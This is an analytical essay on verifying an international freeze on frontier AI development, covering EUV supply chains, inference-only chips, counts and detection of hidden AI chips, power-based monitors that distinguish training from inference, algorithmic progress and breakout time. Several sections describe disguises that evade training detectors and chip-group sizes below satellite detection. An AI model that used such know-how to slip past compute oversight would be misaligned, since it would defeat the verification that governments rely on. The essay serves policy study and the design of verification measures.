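ASML's history gives a rough idea of how long EUV takes to develop. Its demonstration machines had light sources of about 10 watts in 2007. Sources of around 250 watts for commercial production arrived eleven or twelve years later, in 2018 and 2019, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*.

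In autumn 2026 Langdao Silex, a Chinese startup, exhibited an EUV light source that it says exceeds 15 watts. It did not switch the source on, and it probably measured the power at a point where the reading is higher than where ASML measures it. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* cites an estimate that commercial sale is three to five years away. If China took as long as the West did, it would have a production-grade source around 2038. It might be faster, because its engineers know the method works, or slower, because they also need the mirrors and the rest of the machine.

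On this evidence, the EUV chokepoint could plausibly last for most of a ten-year freeze. But it would not be enough to impose a freeze on China, which can already make large numbers of weaker chips with DUV. If China agreed to a freeze, inspectors would have more factories to watch, but probably still few enough to manage.

Over twenty years, it is safer to assume that China will develop a complete chip supply chain of its own. The freeze would then depend on China's continued consent, since the Netherlands and Taiwan could no longer prevent it from making advanced chips. By thirty years, other countries might have done the same, and even a new manufacturing process could be ready, though according to Barnett these take decades to mature. Nobody can forecast an industry thirty years ahead with much confidence, so a freeze planned for that long should not depend on today's monopolies.

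Export controls gave China a strong reason to develop its own chipmaking machines. A halt that applied to everyone would remove the market for new AI chips, and with it some of that motive. But companies would still want better processors for phones and computers. If the freeze allowed these, chip factories would keep improving and could switch back to AI chips if the agreement collapsed, perhaps within months. Freezing EUV machines too would lengthen that breakout time, but it would hold back much of the electronics industry.

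### Chips that can only run models

The hardwired pause described earlier would replace training chips with inference-only ones. At each step of training, the chips calculate how every weight should change and write the new values. Every chip must share its results with the others before the next step can begin, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains, so tens of thousands of them must work as one system. Inference only reads the weights. Both tasks rely on matrix multiplication, so a designer cannot make a chip inference-only just by leaving that operation out.

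The most thorough solution is to make the weights impossible to change. Taalas, a Toronto startup, has done this with its HC1 chip, which has Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model built into its transistors. The chip needs neither high-bandwidth memory (HBM) nor advanced packaging, and TSMC makes it with an older process. A freeze could therefore shut down HBM production and advanced packaging and still allow such chips.

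Taalas claims that the HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens, or fragments of words, per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. AI Central notes that nobody had published an independent test of these figures. The chip stores the weights with such low precision that its answers are worse. Llama 3.1 8B is also tiny by current standards, and a compressed version can run slowly on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer. A leading model would have to be spread over many chips, which is a much harder engineering problem.

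Even the HC1 is not completely fixed. It has a small amount of rewritable memory for adapters, which are sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour. Somebody would have to train an adapter on other hardware, but could then load it onto the chip. Taalas also says it can make the chip with a different model by changing only two of roughly 100 metal layers, and deliver it about two months after receiving the weights. That would make it easy to supply approved models, but just as easy to produce forbidden ones secretly, so inspectors would have to check what each batch contained.

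Holliday describes a more flexible chip that could load different approved models but would restrict the operations that training requires. It would be more useful to customers but would also give attackers more to exploit. A related idea is to limit the connections between chips so that they cannot work together on a large training run. One proposal would cap communication outside an authorised group at 1 gigabyte per second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that chips with such built-in limits do not exist yet, and that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (weights) over ordinary internet connections. Those models are much smaller than the leading ones, but the method is improving.

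Anyone relying on these limits would first want skilled engineers to try to defeat them. A fair test would give a team a rack of the chips, ample time and full documentation, and measure how large a model it could train. It is unclear whether anyone has done this, and a speed test of the HC1 would not show whether the limits can be defeated.

Even a sound restriction on the chip would not restrict how its output is used. At the claimed speed, one HC1 serving a single user continuously would generate about 1.5 billion tokens a day, and a thousand would generate 1.5 trillion. A secret project could train another model on that text (distillation).

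Distillation does not defeat the hardwired pause by itself, because the project would still need training chips. Often the new model would mainly reproduce the old one's abilities. But developers can also have a model attempt thousands of problems whose answers a computer can check, then train on the successful attempts, which can produce a model better than the original. Inference chips would do the most computationally intensive part of that work, so the project would need fewer illicit training chips for the rest.

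Inference can also add to a model's abilities without any training. Current reasoning models do better when they run for longer, and Barnett warns that a model able to do AI research could find more efficient training methods through inference alone. The hardwired pause is therefore safest if it begins while the approved models are still poor researchers. Fast inference chips would make it more dangerous to approve a model by mistake. Earlier American controls also neglected inference. According to ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, they concentrated on training and left China with good access to Nvidia's H20, a chip well suited to inference.

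### How the existing chips would wear out

If production stopped, the chips already in use would keep working until they failed. If a fraction *f* of the working chips fails each year, the share still working after *t* years is (1 − *f*)ᵗ. At an assumed failure rate of 9 per cent, 39 per cent would be left after ten years and 6 per cent after thirty. These shares are very sensitive to the assumed rate.

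| Yearly failure rate | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years | Left after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 74% | 54% | 40% |
| 9% | 39% | 15% | 6% |
| 20% | 11% | 1% | 0.1% |

Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. If 9 per cent of the remaining chips failed each year, about 1.2 million would still work after thirty years, more than ten times the minimum Fithian gives for training GPT-6 Astra. The total would take about 56 years to fall below 100,000, or 24 years if 20 per cent failed each year.

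A constant failure rate is a simplification, because chips may fail more often as they age. But owners would have good reasons to look after hardware they could not replace. They could run it at lower power, repair it with parts from broken machines and keep spares in storage, where chips would hardly wear. Companies now discard AI chips after a few years largely because better ones are on sale. That reason would disappear under a freeze, so the current replacement rate is a poor guide to how long chips would last.

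Waiting for chips to fail would also favour governments that cheat. A government that hid 150,000 chips in storage could still have nearly all of them decades later, when the declared stock had shrunk to a fraction of its size. Training methods would probably have improved by then, making each hidden chip more useful. A freeze on production therefore needs a way to find old chips and retire them on a schedule, before the declared ones wear out and the hidden ones become an advantage.

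## Could existing AI chips be found and checked?

Governments could probably find most of the world's AI chips, because a few companies own most of them and keep them in large data centres. But governments could not be sure of finding every chip, and a hidden group of chips is much harder to detect if it fits in an ordinary building. Checking what known chips are doing looks easier. Researchers showed in 2026 that power measurements can usually be used to distinguish training from inference, though they worked mostly with single chips and simulations.

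### Three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a hardware agreement into three tasks for governments: stopping prohibited uses of monitored chips, keeping new chips from being diverted on their way from the factory, and finding hidden chips. They compared eight published proposals and found that the proposals concentrated on monitored chips.

They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. As training methods improve, smaller groups of chips become dangerous, so an agreement has to cover them too. Inspectors can cope with this at a monitored site, because they check each chip individually and can have the whole building's power cut if they are in doubt. Governments can also keep tracking new chips as long as only a few factories make them. But a smaller hidden group is harder to find, because it needs less electricity, less cooling equipment and fewer staff, and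 could fit in many more buildings.

If governments track every new chip, they need to search for existing chips only once, at the start of the agreement. Any chips they miss could remain usable for decades.

### A count of the world's chips

The best public count of AI chips is *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten use it to put the total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Epoch AI has traced only about 15 per cent of the total, or 3 million chips, to specific facilities.

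The world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to estimates Epoch AI published in January 2026 and reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Many of the individual chips are weaker than an H100.

The search would be easier than the figure of 15 per cent suggests. Epoch AI looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources, whereas a government could demand inventories from every owner. Ownership is also very concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025.

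The ownership figures are less certain than they sound, however, because Epoch AI did not trace individual chips to their buyers. Nvidia had disclosed that its four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divided that revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates, then adjusted the results to fit each company's spending on equipment. The figures are good evidence that Microsoft owns a very large number of chips, but they do not show where any of them are.

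Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would still be ten times Fithian's minimum of 100,000 for training GPT-6 Astra. Governments would have to account for 99.5 per cent of the world's stock to be sure that nobody had hidden 100,000 chips, and 99.95 per cent to rule out a hidden group of 10,000.

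Some of the missing chips are probably in China. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s there, which could be enough for anywhere from one large secret project to several. They think governments probably don't have large secret facilities yet, but may build them as they come to see AI as a strategic asset.

### What each kind of evidence can reveal

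Scher and colleagues would start with several years of sales records from chip designers and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Even secret government programmes have probably bought chips from a supplier that kept records. National authorities could compare the sales with what each owner declares, and foreign inspectors could check a sample. The records identify buyers but may not show where the chips are now, especially if the buyer has resold them.

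Company accounts and tax filings offer a second check, because businesses normally deduct the cost of expensive equipment over several years. A company that deducted the cost of 10,000 chips but declared only 6,000 to inspectors would have to explain the difference. This check would be of little use against a government project with no public accounts.

Electricity use gives a better idea of where chips are. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, a data centre draws about 1 kilowatt for each H100-equivalent, so a site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts (MW). It draws this much day and night, while most commercial buildings use far less at night. An electricity company can easily pick out such a customer, but cannot tell from consumption alone that it is running AI, because aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock. American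 officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW.

Inspectors could visit every data centre above 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, though this is probably an undercount. If the threshold were 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 H100-equivalents, the sites to check would include millions of ordinary businesses in the United States alone. Foreign inspectors would also need cooperation from the local electricity company, and therefore from the country's government.

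Satellites can be used to search for AI chips without anyone's permission. Analysts look mainly for cooling equipment, since the chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, but it has cooling towers or large chillers normally found on much bigger buildings. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. Smaller sites are harder to identify. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

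An image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Aircraft can take sharper pictures, but a government can close its airspace. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise can help confirm a suspected underground site, but they have to be placed nearby, so they can't be used to search a whole country.

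Informants can reveal sites that look ordinary from outside. A large data centre employs researchers, technicians and builders, any of whom might report it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use, but consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a site and how loyal they are. A small site run by a few carefully chosen people is therefore also the hardest to find through informants.

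### The gap between 10,000 chips and 16

Satellites reliably find only sites with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is 625 times the 16 that MIRI's agreement allows in an unmonitored group of chips. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of sites with MIRI's calculation of how quickly each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which the agreement bans a training run.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's deadline for monitoring |
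|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like a hospital's | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 100 kW | A container with ordinary air conditioning | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 16 kW | Nothing distinctive | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the largest sites, the deadlines roughly match the time a group of chips of each size would need for a banned run. If the search kept to schedule, authorities would reach most groups before those groups could finish a run. The largest sites could finish within hours, so the drafters want inspectors there on the first day. Owners of small groups would have to declare them within months, but the drafters allow two years to find undeclared ones.

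Satellites cannot help find the smallest groups of chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on sales records, payments to owners who hand in their chips, undercover operations against illegal dealers, and whistleblowers. They rate sales records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors, even for groups of 16 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic, because smaller sites leave fewer records and fewer people know about them. Nobody has attempted such a search, so both views are judgments. The methods Scher and colleagues propose are much like ordinary police work, which could work against companies and universities. They seem less likely to work against a government that hides chips from foreign inspectors, because it also controls the police.

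A higher limit would narrow the gap. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would ban clusters capable of more than 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 10,000 H100s, which is close to the size that satellites can find. But it would also require licences for clusters above 10¹⁷, or about 100 H100s, and clusters of that size are as hard to see as those at MIRI's limit.

Supporters of a looser standard reply that small groups of chips do not matter, because training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips for months. A site that large would draw at least 100 MW, ten times the level at which satellites can reliably detect one. Its owner would have to buy a noticeable share of the world's chips and keep a large workforce from revealing the site. Baker and colleagues likewise limit their study to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Koopmanschap and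 Barten agree that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, though they do not think governments could completely rule it out.

The reply is persuasive for new leading models trained from scratch, but much less so for further training of existing ones. At the speeds MIRI assumes, 1,000 H100s could reach the agreement's limit for modifying a finished model, 10²³ operations, in 28 hours. A site of that size would probably not be detected by satellite. The reply will also become weaker as training methods improve. Today's detection methods might therefore be good enough to prevent a successor to GPT-6 Astra, but not to enforce MIRI's limits.

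### How inspectors could tell inference from training

At a declared site, inspectors would first count the chips and check that no undeclared cables leave the building. They would then install cameras and sensors that the operator cannot secretly alter. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first, because remote checks are not yet reliable. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off.

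#### Measuring power

Only training calculates new weights and writes them, and these extra steps change how much power a chip draws from moment to moment.

Chips already report their own power use, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected these readings once a second from nine types of Nvidia chip. They used them to build a classifier, a program that distinguishes training from other work, which was right 98.2 per cent of the time. They then devised 20 ways to disguise training and tested the classifier on each without having shown it that one before. It still caught at least 90 per cent of training in 15 of the 20, but its accuracy was only 43 to 87 per cent in the hardest cases. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so inspectors could trust them only if the chips protected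 the readings from tampering.

Inspectors could avoid that problem by using their own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. They also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The classifier caught three of them at least 99 per cent of the time, but the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule raised the figure for the fourth to at least 98 per cent. A determined operator might still find a disguise that no existing rule catches.

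Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried to remove this dependence on known disguises. He recorded an H200's supply current while the chip was idle or doing inference, and had the monitor flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short recordings that contained training, whether disguised or not. It also caught all 188 episodes of training mixed in with inference, usually within about three seconds.

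The result is impressive, but it comes from one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the monitor. The monitor also needs a complete and uncorrupted recording of the permitted work. If some permitted work is missing, the monitor raises constant alarms, which inspectors would notice. But if an operator has corrupted the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong.

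Fitting a sensor to every chip would be a major undertaking in a data centre with 100,000 of them. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked instead for signs of training in a whole building's power use. The chips in a large training run exchange results about once a second and draw less power while they do, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In simulations, their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

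The best disguise tested hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result to roughly two to four times the usual amount. A real run would last for months and give inspectors many more chances to detect it, although a disguise that works one day may also work the next. The simulations may not match a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms.

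False alarms could become a serious problem if many chips were monitored. Kimpson's single-chip monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. However, one alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate. Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run should set off thousands of sensors at once. The method for whole buildings looks more manageable, since a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent over a day's observation would mean about one false alarm a day across 1,000 data centres.

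Power measurements can show that training is happening, but not whether it is allowed. MIRI's agreement would permit some training with approval, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that developers submit the code for such runs to inspectors.

#### Recording and rerunning the work

To check an operator's claims about the inference it runs, inspectors need a record of the data entering and leaving the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on the cables between the data centre and the outside world. For each piece of data, it would calculate a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the data. The operator would store the data and inspectors would receive only the hashes, so they would not see customers' messages or the company's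 model. Inspectors could later choose some hashes and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

Both sides could observe the signals inside the device, so neither would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. Nobody has built it yet, but the designers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device is meant to stop the operator from sending the results of secret training out of the building unnoticed, but it could not prevent the training itself.

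Inspectors would need to check only a small sample of the records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them at random, their chance of picking at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With 3,200 checks, they would have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who had falsified one in a thousand, however many records there were. If only one in ten thousand were false, they would need about 32,000 checks for the same chance.

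The formula holds only if a check always exposes a false record. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing companies that run AI models, gives an example in which a check exposes a false answer only 1 per cent of the time. If a tenth of all answers were false, auditors would need about 3,000 checks to be 95 per cent sure of catching the company. If one in a thousand were false, they would need about 300,000, which is still a small number for a service that answers billions of requests a day.

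In each check, the inspector reruns the declared model on the same input and compares the answers. Even an honest operator's answers may not match exactly, because small rounding differences between runs can change the text. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) deal with this by having the operator and the inspector use the same random seed, a number that fixes the random choices a model makes as it writes. The inspector can then compare each token with what a trusted copy of the model would have produced, which leaves the operator little room to substitute something else. Karvonen and colleagues have released working software for this, making rerunning one of the more mature methods.

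Rerunning can confirm that the declared work took place, but the chips might have done other work as well. Baker and colleagues therefore propose adding up the computing that the declared work required and comparing it with the site's total, estimated from power use. In a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a 1 per cent error could hide the work of 1,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days.

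If the goal were to prevent a new leading model, a somewhat larger error at each site would be acceptable. But with an error of 5 per cent, a country with 2 million chips could gain the equivalent of 100,000 chips if it could combine the unexplained computing at different sites. A hidden site could also train on text that an approved model had produced openly, and no check on the declared site would reveal this.

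#### Security features on the chip

The chip itself could eventually provide the most precise evidence. With secure boot, it would start only with approved software, and it could keep a protected log of its work for inspectors to analyse. Some chips already have versions of these features to protect against hackers. Inspectors from a rival country would still have to trust the companies that designed and made the chips. Baker and colleagues also warn that owners might need to replace chips that are not secure enough. A halt in production would make this difficult, so inspectors would depend mainly on sensors and other devices attached to existing chips.

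Researchers disagree about how close those devices are to being ready. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technological obstacle to tracking shipments, inspecting data centres or monitoring chips at data-centre level. They give low ratings to location tracking and monitoring built into the chips, for which they say not even working prototypes exist. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and expect operators to be able to get around both the built-in features and the external devices until much more research is done. The experiments of 2026 are encouraging but support the cautious view, because nobody appears to have tried the methods on a full-sized data centre whose operator was doing everything possible to defeat them.

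## How long would a computing limit hold as training methods improve?

Training methods keep improving, so a fixed computing limit excludes less each year. Published estimates of this progress imply that developers could match the abilities of a leading 2025 model within MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP after between eighteen months and eight years. The limit would last longer if a shortage of computing also slowed the search for better methods. There is some evidence that it would, but only from very small experiments.

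### The arithmetic

If better training methods cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of *g* each year, an ability that takes *C* FLOP to train today will take *C*/*g*ᵗ FLOP after *t* years. A limit of *L* FLOP stops excluding that ability after ln(*C*/*L*) / ln(*g*) years.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times MIRI's ceiling, to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. If methods improve threefold each year, in about 5.7 years somebody could train an equally capable model without exceeding the ceiling. This would take about 3.5 years at sixfold improvement and about 15 years at 1.5-fold. For the ceiling to prevent it for thirty years, the yearly improvement would have to stay below about 1.23-fold. The computing needed for a given ability would then take more than three years to halve, compared with less than eight months at threefold improvement.

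The formula cannot hold forever, because at a tenfold yearly improvement, training Grok 4 would take less than one operation after 27 years. Progress must slow at some point, but nobody knows when, and the slowdown could easily come after the limit has stopped being useful.

Progress is also less steady than the formula implies. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that could come with little warning, while steady progress would give governments time to see that the limit was failing. A completely different approach to AI might need far less computing from the start.

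The formula also counts only training, but models can gain ability from longer inference. Barnett points out that if dangerous abilities required a lot of inference, people could probably get them only in large data centres, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

### How fast methods improve

The threefold figure in MIRI's draft comes from Anson Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023. Their estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It also assumes, incorrectly, that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that this assumption could have made the estimate much too high or too low.

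Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) later estimated, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, that better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year. They combined results from 38 tests into one capability score for each of 179 models. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing, they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Models in the same generation differ in size but share the same methods, so any difference in score should come from computing alone. On average, the score rose by 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training FLOP. Leading models also gained 0.297 points a year that extra computing could not explain, which gives a yearly factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

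That result depends heavily on the choice of Llama models. The first two generations give a factor of 4 or 5, while the third gives 20. Ho and colleagues do not know why. Their full range is from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

The highest estimates are for a slightly different measure, catch-up progress, which is how quickly the computing needed to match an existing model's ability falls. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 to track the least computing any model had so far used to reach each level of ability. That minimum fell 16-fold a year at the median level, and almost 60-fold in an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most. He forecast a 20-fold fall each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

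A critic discussing *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that results for individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to nearly 30,000-fold a year, which suggests an unreliable method. He also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, caused the high figures. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Newer models may also score well partly because their developers trained them with the tests in mind. Even so, the critic agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up and forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the following year.

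Catch-up is faster partly because developers can train a new model on the output of a stronger one. The catch-up rate is therefore the right measure for the Grok 4 example, since Grok 4 and better models already exist. But it probably overstates how quickly anyone could reach an ability that no model yet has, because there would be no stronger model to train on. An agreement against superintelligence mainly concerns abilities that no model yet has.

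Ho returned to the question in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess for the rate of improvement was tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 50-fold, but he warned that the evidence was poor. The guess includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions, for which developers publish very little data. Other estimates are lower. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold from the falling prices of openly available models, though those prices reflect the cost of running a model more than of training it.

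In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from small experiments and got one of the lowest estimates, 2.1-fold. The table applies the main estimates to Grok 4. Its last column gives the extra time governments would gain by setting the limit a hundred times lower, at 10²² FLOP.

| Yearly improvement | Basis | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Extra years with a limit of 10²² |
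|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23 | Needed for a thirty-year limit | 30 | 22 |
| 1.5 | Illustration of slow progress | 15 | 11 |
| 2.1 | Small experiments, extrapolated | 8.4 | 6.2 |
| 3 | Models from 2012 to 2023 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 6 | Leading models, 2025 estimate | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | Ho's best guess in 2026 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 16 | Catch-up, median | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 60 | Catch-up, weighted average | 1.5 | 1.1 |

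These times may be too long, because xAI probably used more computing than it needed. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If training efficiency triples each year, developers could match GPT-5 within the limit after 4.2 years, compared with 5.7 years for Grok 4. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At the same rate of progress, developers could match it within the limit after little more than a year.

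### Would progress slow if computing were scarce?

All these estimates come from a period when developers had more computing power each year. A freeze would change that, so past rates of improvement may be a poor guide to progress under it.

Gundlach and colleagues offer the best evidence that progress would slow. They trained small language models, removed one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more computing the model needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the computing. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient than with the LSTM, the design that came before the transformer. Even allowing for untested improvements, they estimated a total gain of less than 100-fold. Ho's work in 2024 had implied a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

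Gundlach and colleagues explain much of the gap by scale. When they trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing, from about 8-fold to 29-fold. Extending the trend to the scale of leading models in 2023 gives an advantage of several hundredfold. A second change, a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, also helps large models more than small ones. Together, the two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Much of the apparently steady progress in training methods may therefore have come from using a couple of good ideas at increasing scale.

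If so, a cap on training would slow progress in two ways. Developers could no longer get more out of existing ideas by training larger models. They would also find it harder to recognise the next important idea, because it might look unremarkable in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing, including legal ones, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress".

One estimate is that training methods for very small models, which use about 10¹⁶ FLOP, might have improved only 20-fold in ten years, or about 35 per cent a year. At that rate, models trained within MIRI's ceiling would take about 21 years to match Grok 4's abilities. But the ceiling allows training runs a hundred million times larger, and expecting progress to be as slow at that scale would be optimistic.

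The experiments have other limitations. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and the conclusions about 2023 depend on extending a trend across several orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues did not test post-training or better data. Ho thinks data could explain much of recent progress, because capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute. In one early example, developers trained a small model called DistilBERT on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities and took 3 per cent as much computing to train.

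A freeze might do little to slow progress from better data, because developers often produce that data by running existing models, which both MIRI's agreement and the hardwired pause would allow. Small experiments could also continue unless governments restricted research itself. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP per run, a ten-thousandth of what MIRI's agreement would let anyone use without telling the authorities.

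Nobody seems to have measured what happens to a research field when its computing stops growing, and Epoch AI lists this as an open question. Progress would probably slow, perhaps a great deal. But even if the yearly improvement in training methods fell to twofold, the limit would keep Grok 4's abilities out of reach for only nine years.

### Lowering the limit

Governments could offset better training methods by lowering the limit each year. If efficiency tripled annually, they would have to lower it from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ after ten years to exclude the same abilities. A single H100 could complete a training run of that size in about five hours.

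The largest permitted group of unmonitored chips would have to shrink at the same rate. The limit in MIRI's agreement would start at 16 H100-equivalents and fall to one after about two and a half years of threefold annual progress. Scher and colleagues expect ordinary consumer computers to become dangerous eventually. They are not sure anyone could monitor these machines, and they think it would be wrong to try.

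Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level at which a control stops working because violations need too little computing. For satellite searches, that point is about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a forbidden project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 10,000 after 2.1 years. If they become ten times as efficient each year, that would take one year. Satellite searches that can reliably find such a project now might then miss it.

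### Breakout time

Diplomats used breakout time to measure nuclear risk in the 2015 deal with Iran. For AI, breakout time would be how long a country needs to reach a forbidden capability after abandoning an agreement. That depends on how many chips the country has, how much computing the capability takes, and how good the country's existing models and methods are.

Suppose a country has 100,000 H100-equivalents in inspected data centres and expels the inspectors. At the speed MIRI assumes, these chips could match the computation used to train Grok 4 in about two months. Nobody knows how much computation a truly dangerous system would need, but suppose it were a hundred times as much, or 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. With today's methods, the training run would last 16 years, long enough for other countries to respond. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after five years the run would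 last about 24 days. The country's breakout time would have fallen this far without it adding any chips or breaking the training limit. The same improvements could also lead to a dangerous rush when the freeze ended.

Lowering the training limit can lengthen breakout time, because a country that leaves the agreement then starts with weaker models and less experience of large training runs. The starting point is especially important in AI because a more capable model can help its developers build the next one, whereas each kilogram of enriched uranium takes roughly as much work as the last. Progress may therefore be fastest just before a system becomes dangerous, and a limit set just below that level might leave almost no time to react.

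Governments could instead decide how much warning they need and set the limit accordingly. If they needed at least a year, they might aim for two or three, because any estimate of breakout time could be badly wrong.

However, a lower limit on new training would not weaken existing models, so a country that broke the freeze could start from any of today's leading models whose weights it had. It could also improve them without retraining from scratch. Epoch AI cites an estimate that individual post-training techniques usually improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would.

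Keeping the number of chips low is a more dependable way to lengthen breakout time, because halving the number doubles the time any training run takes. This is one of the better arguments for freezing hardware rather than limiting its use.

### Training at many sites

Distributed training uses chips at separate sites. Sharing results after every step would be too slow, so in a common version, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. This greatly reduces the data they have to exchange.

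Distributed training could help people get around a limit on the size of unmonitored groups of chips. One group of 16 H100s would need two years for a training run of 10²⁴ operations. A hundred such groups would need about a week, or longer in practice because they would lose some efficiency by working together. To match the training of Grok 4, 10,000 groups would need about five weeks. Distributed training makes a project of that size easier to spread out, but the project would still need 160,000 chips. It becomes much more useful to cheats once better methods have reduced the total computing they need.

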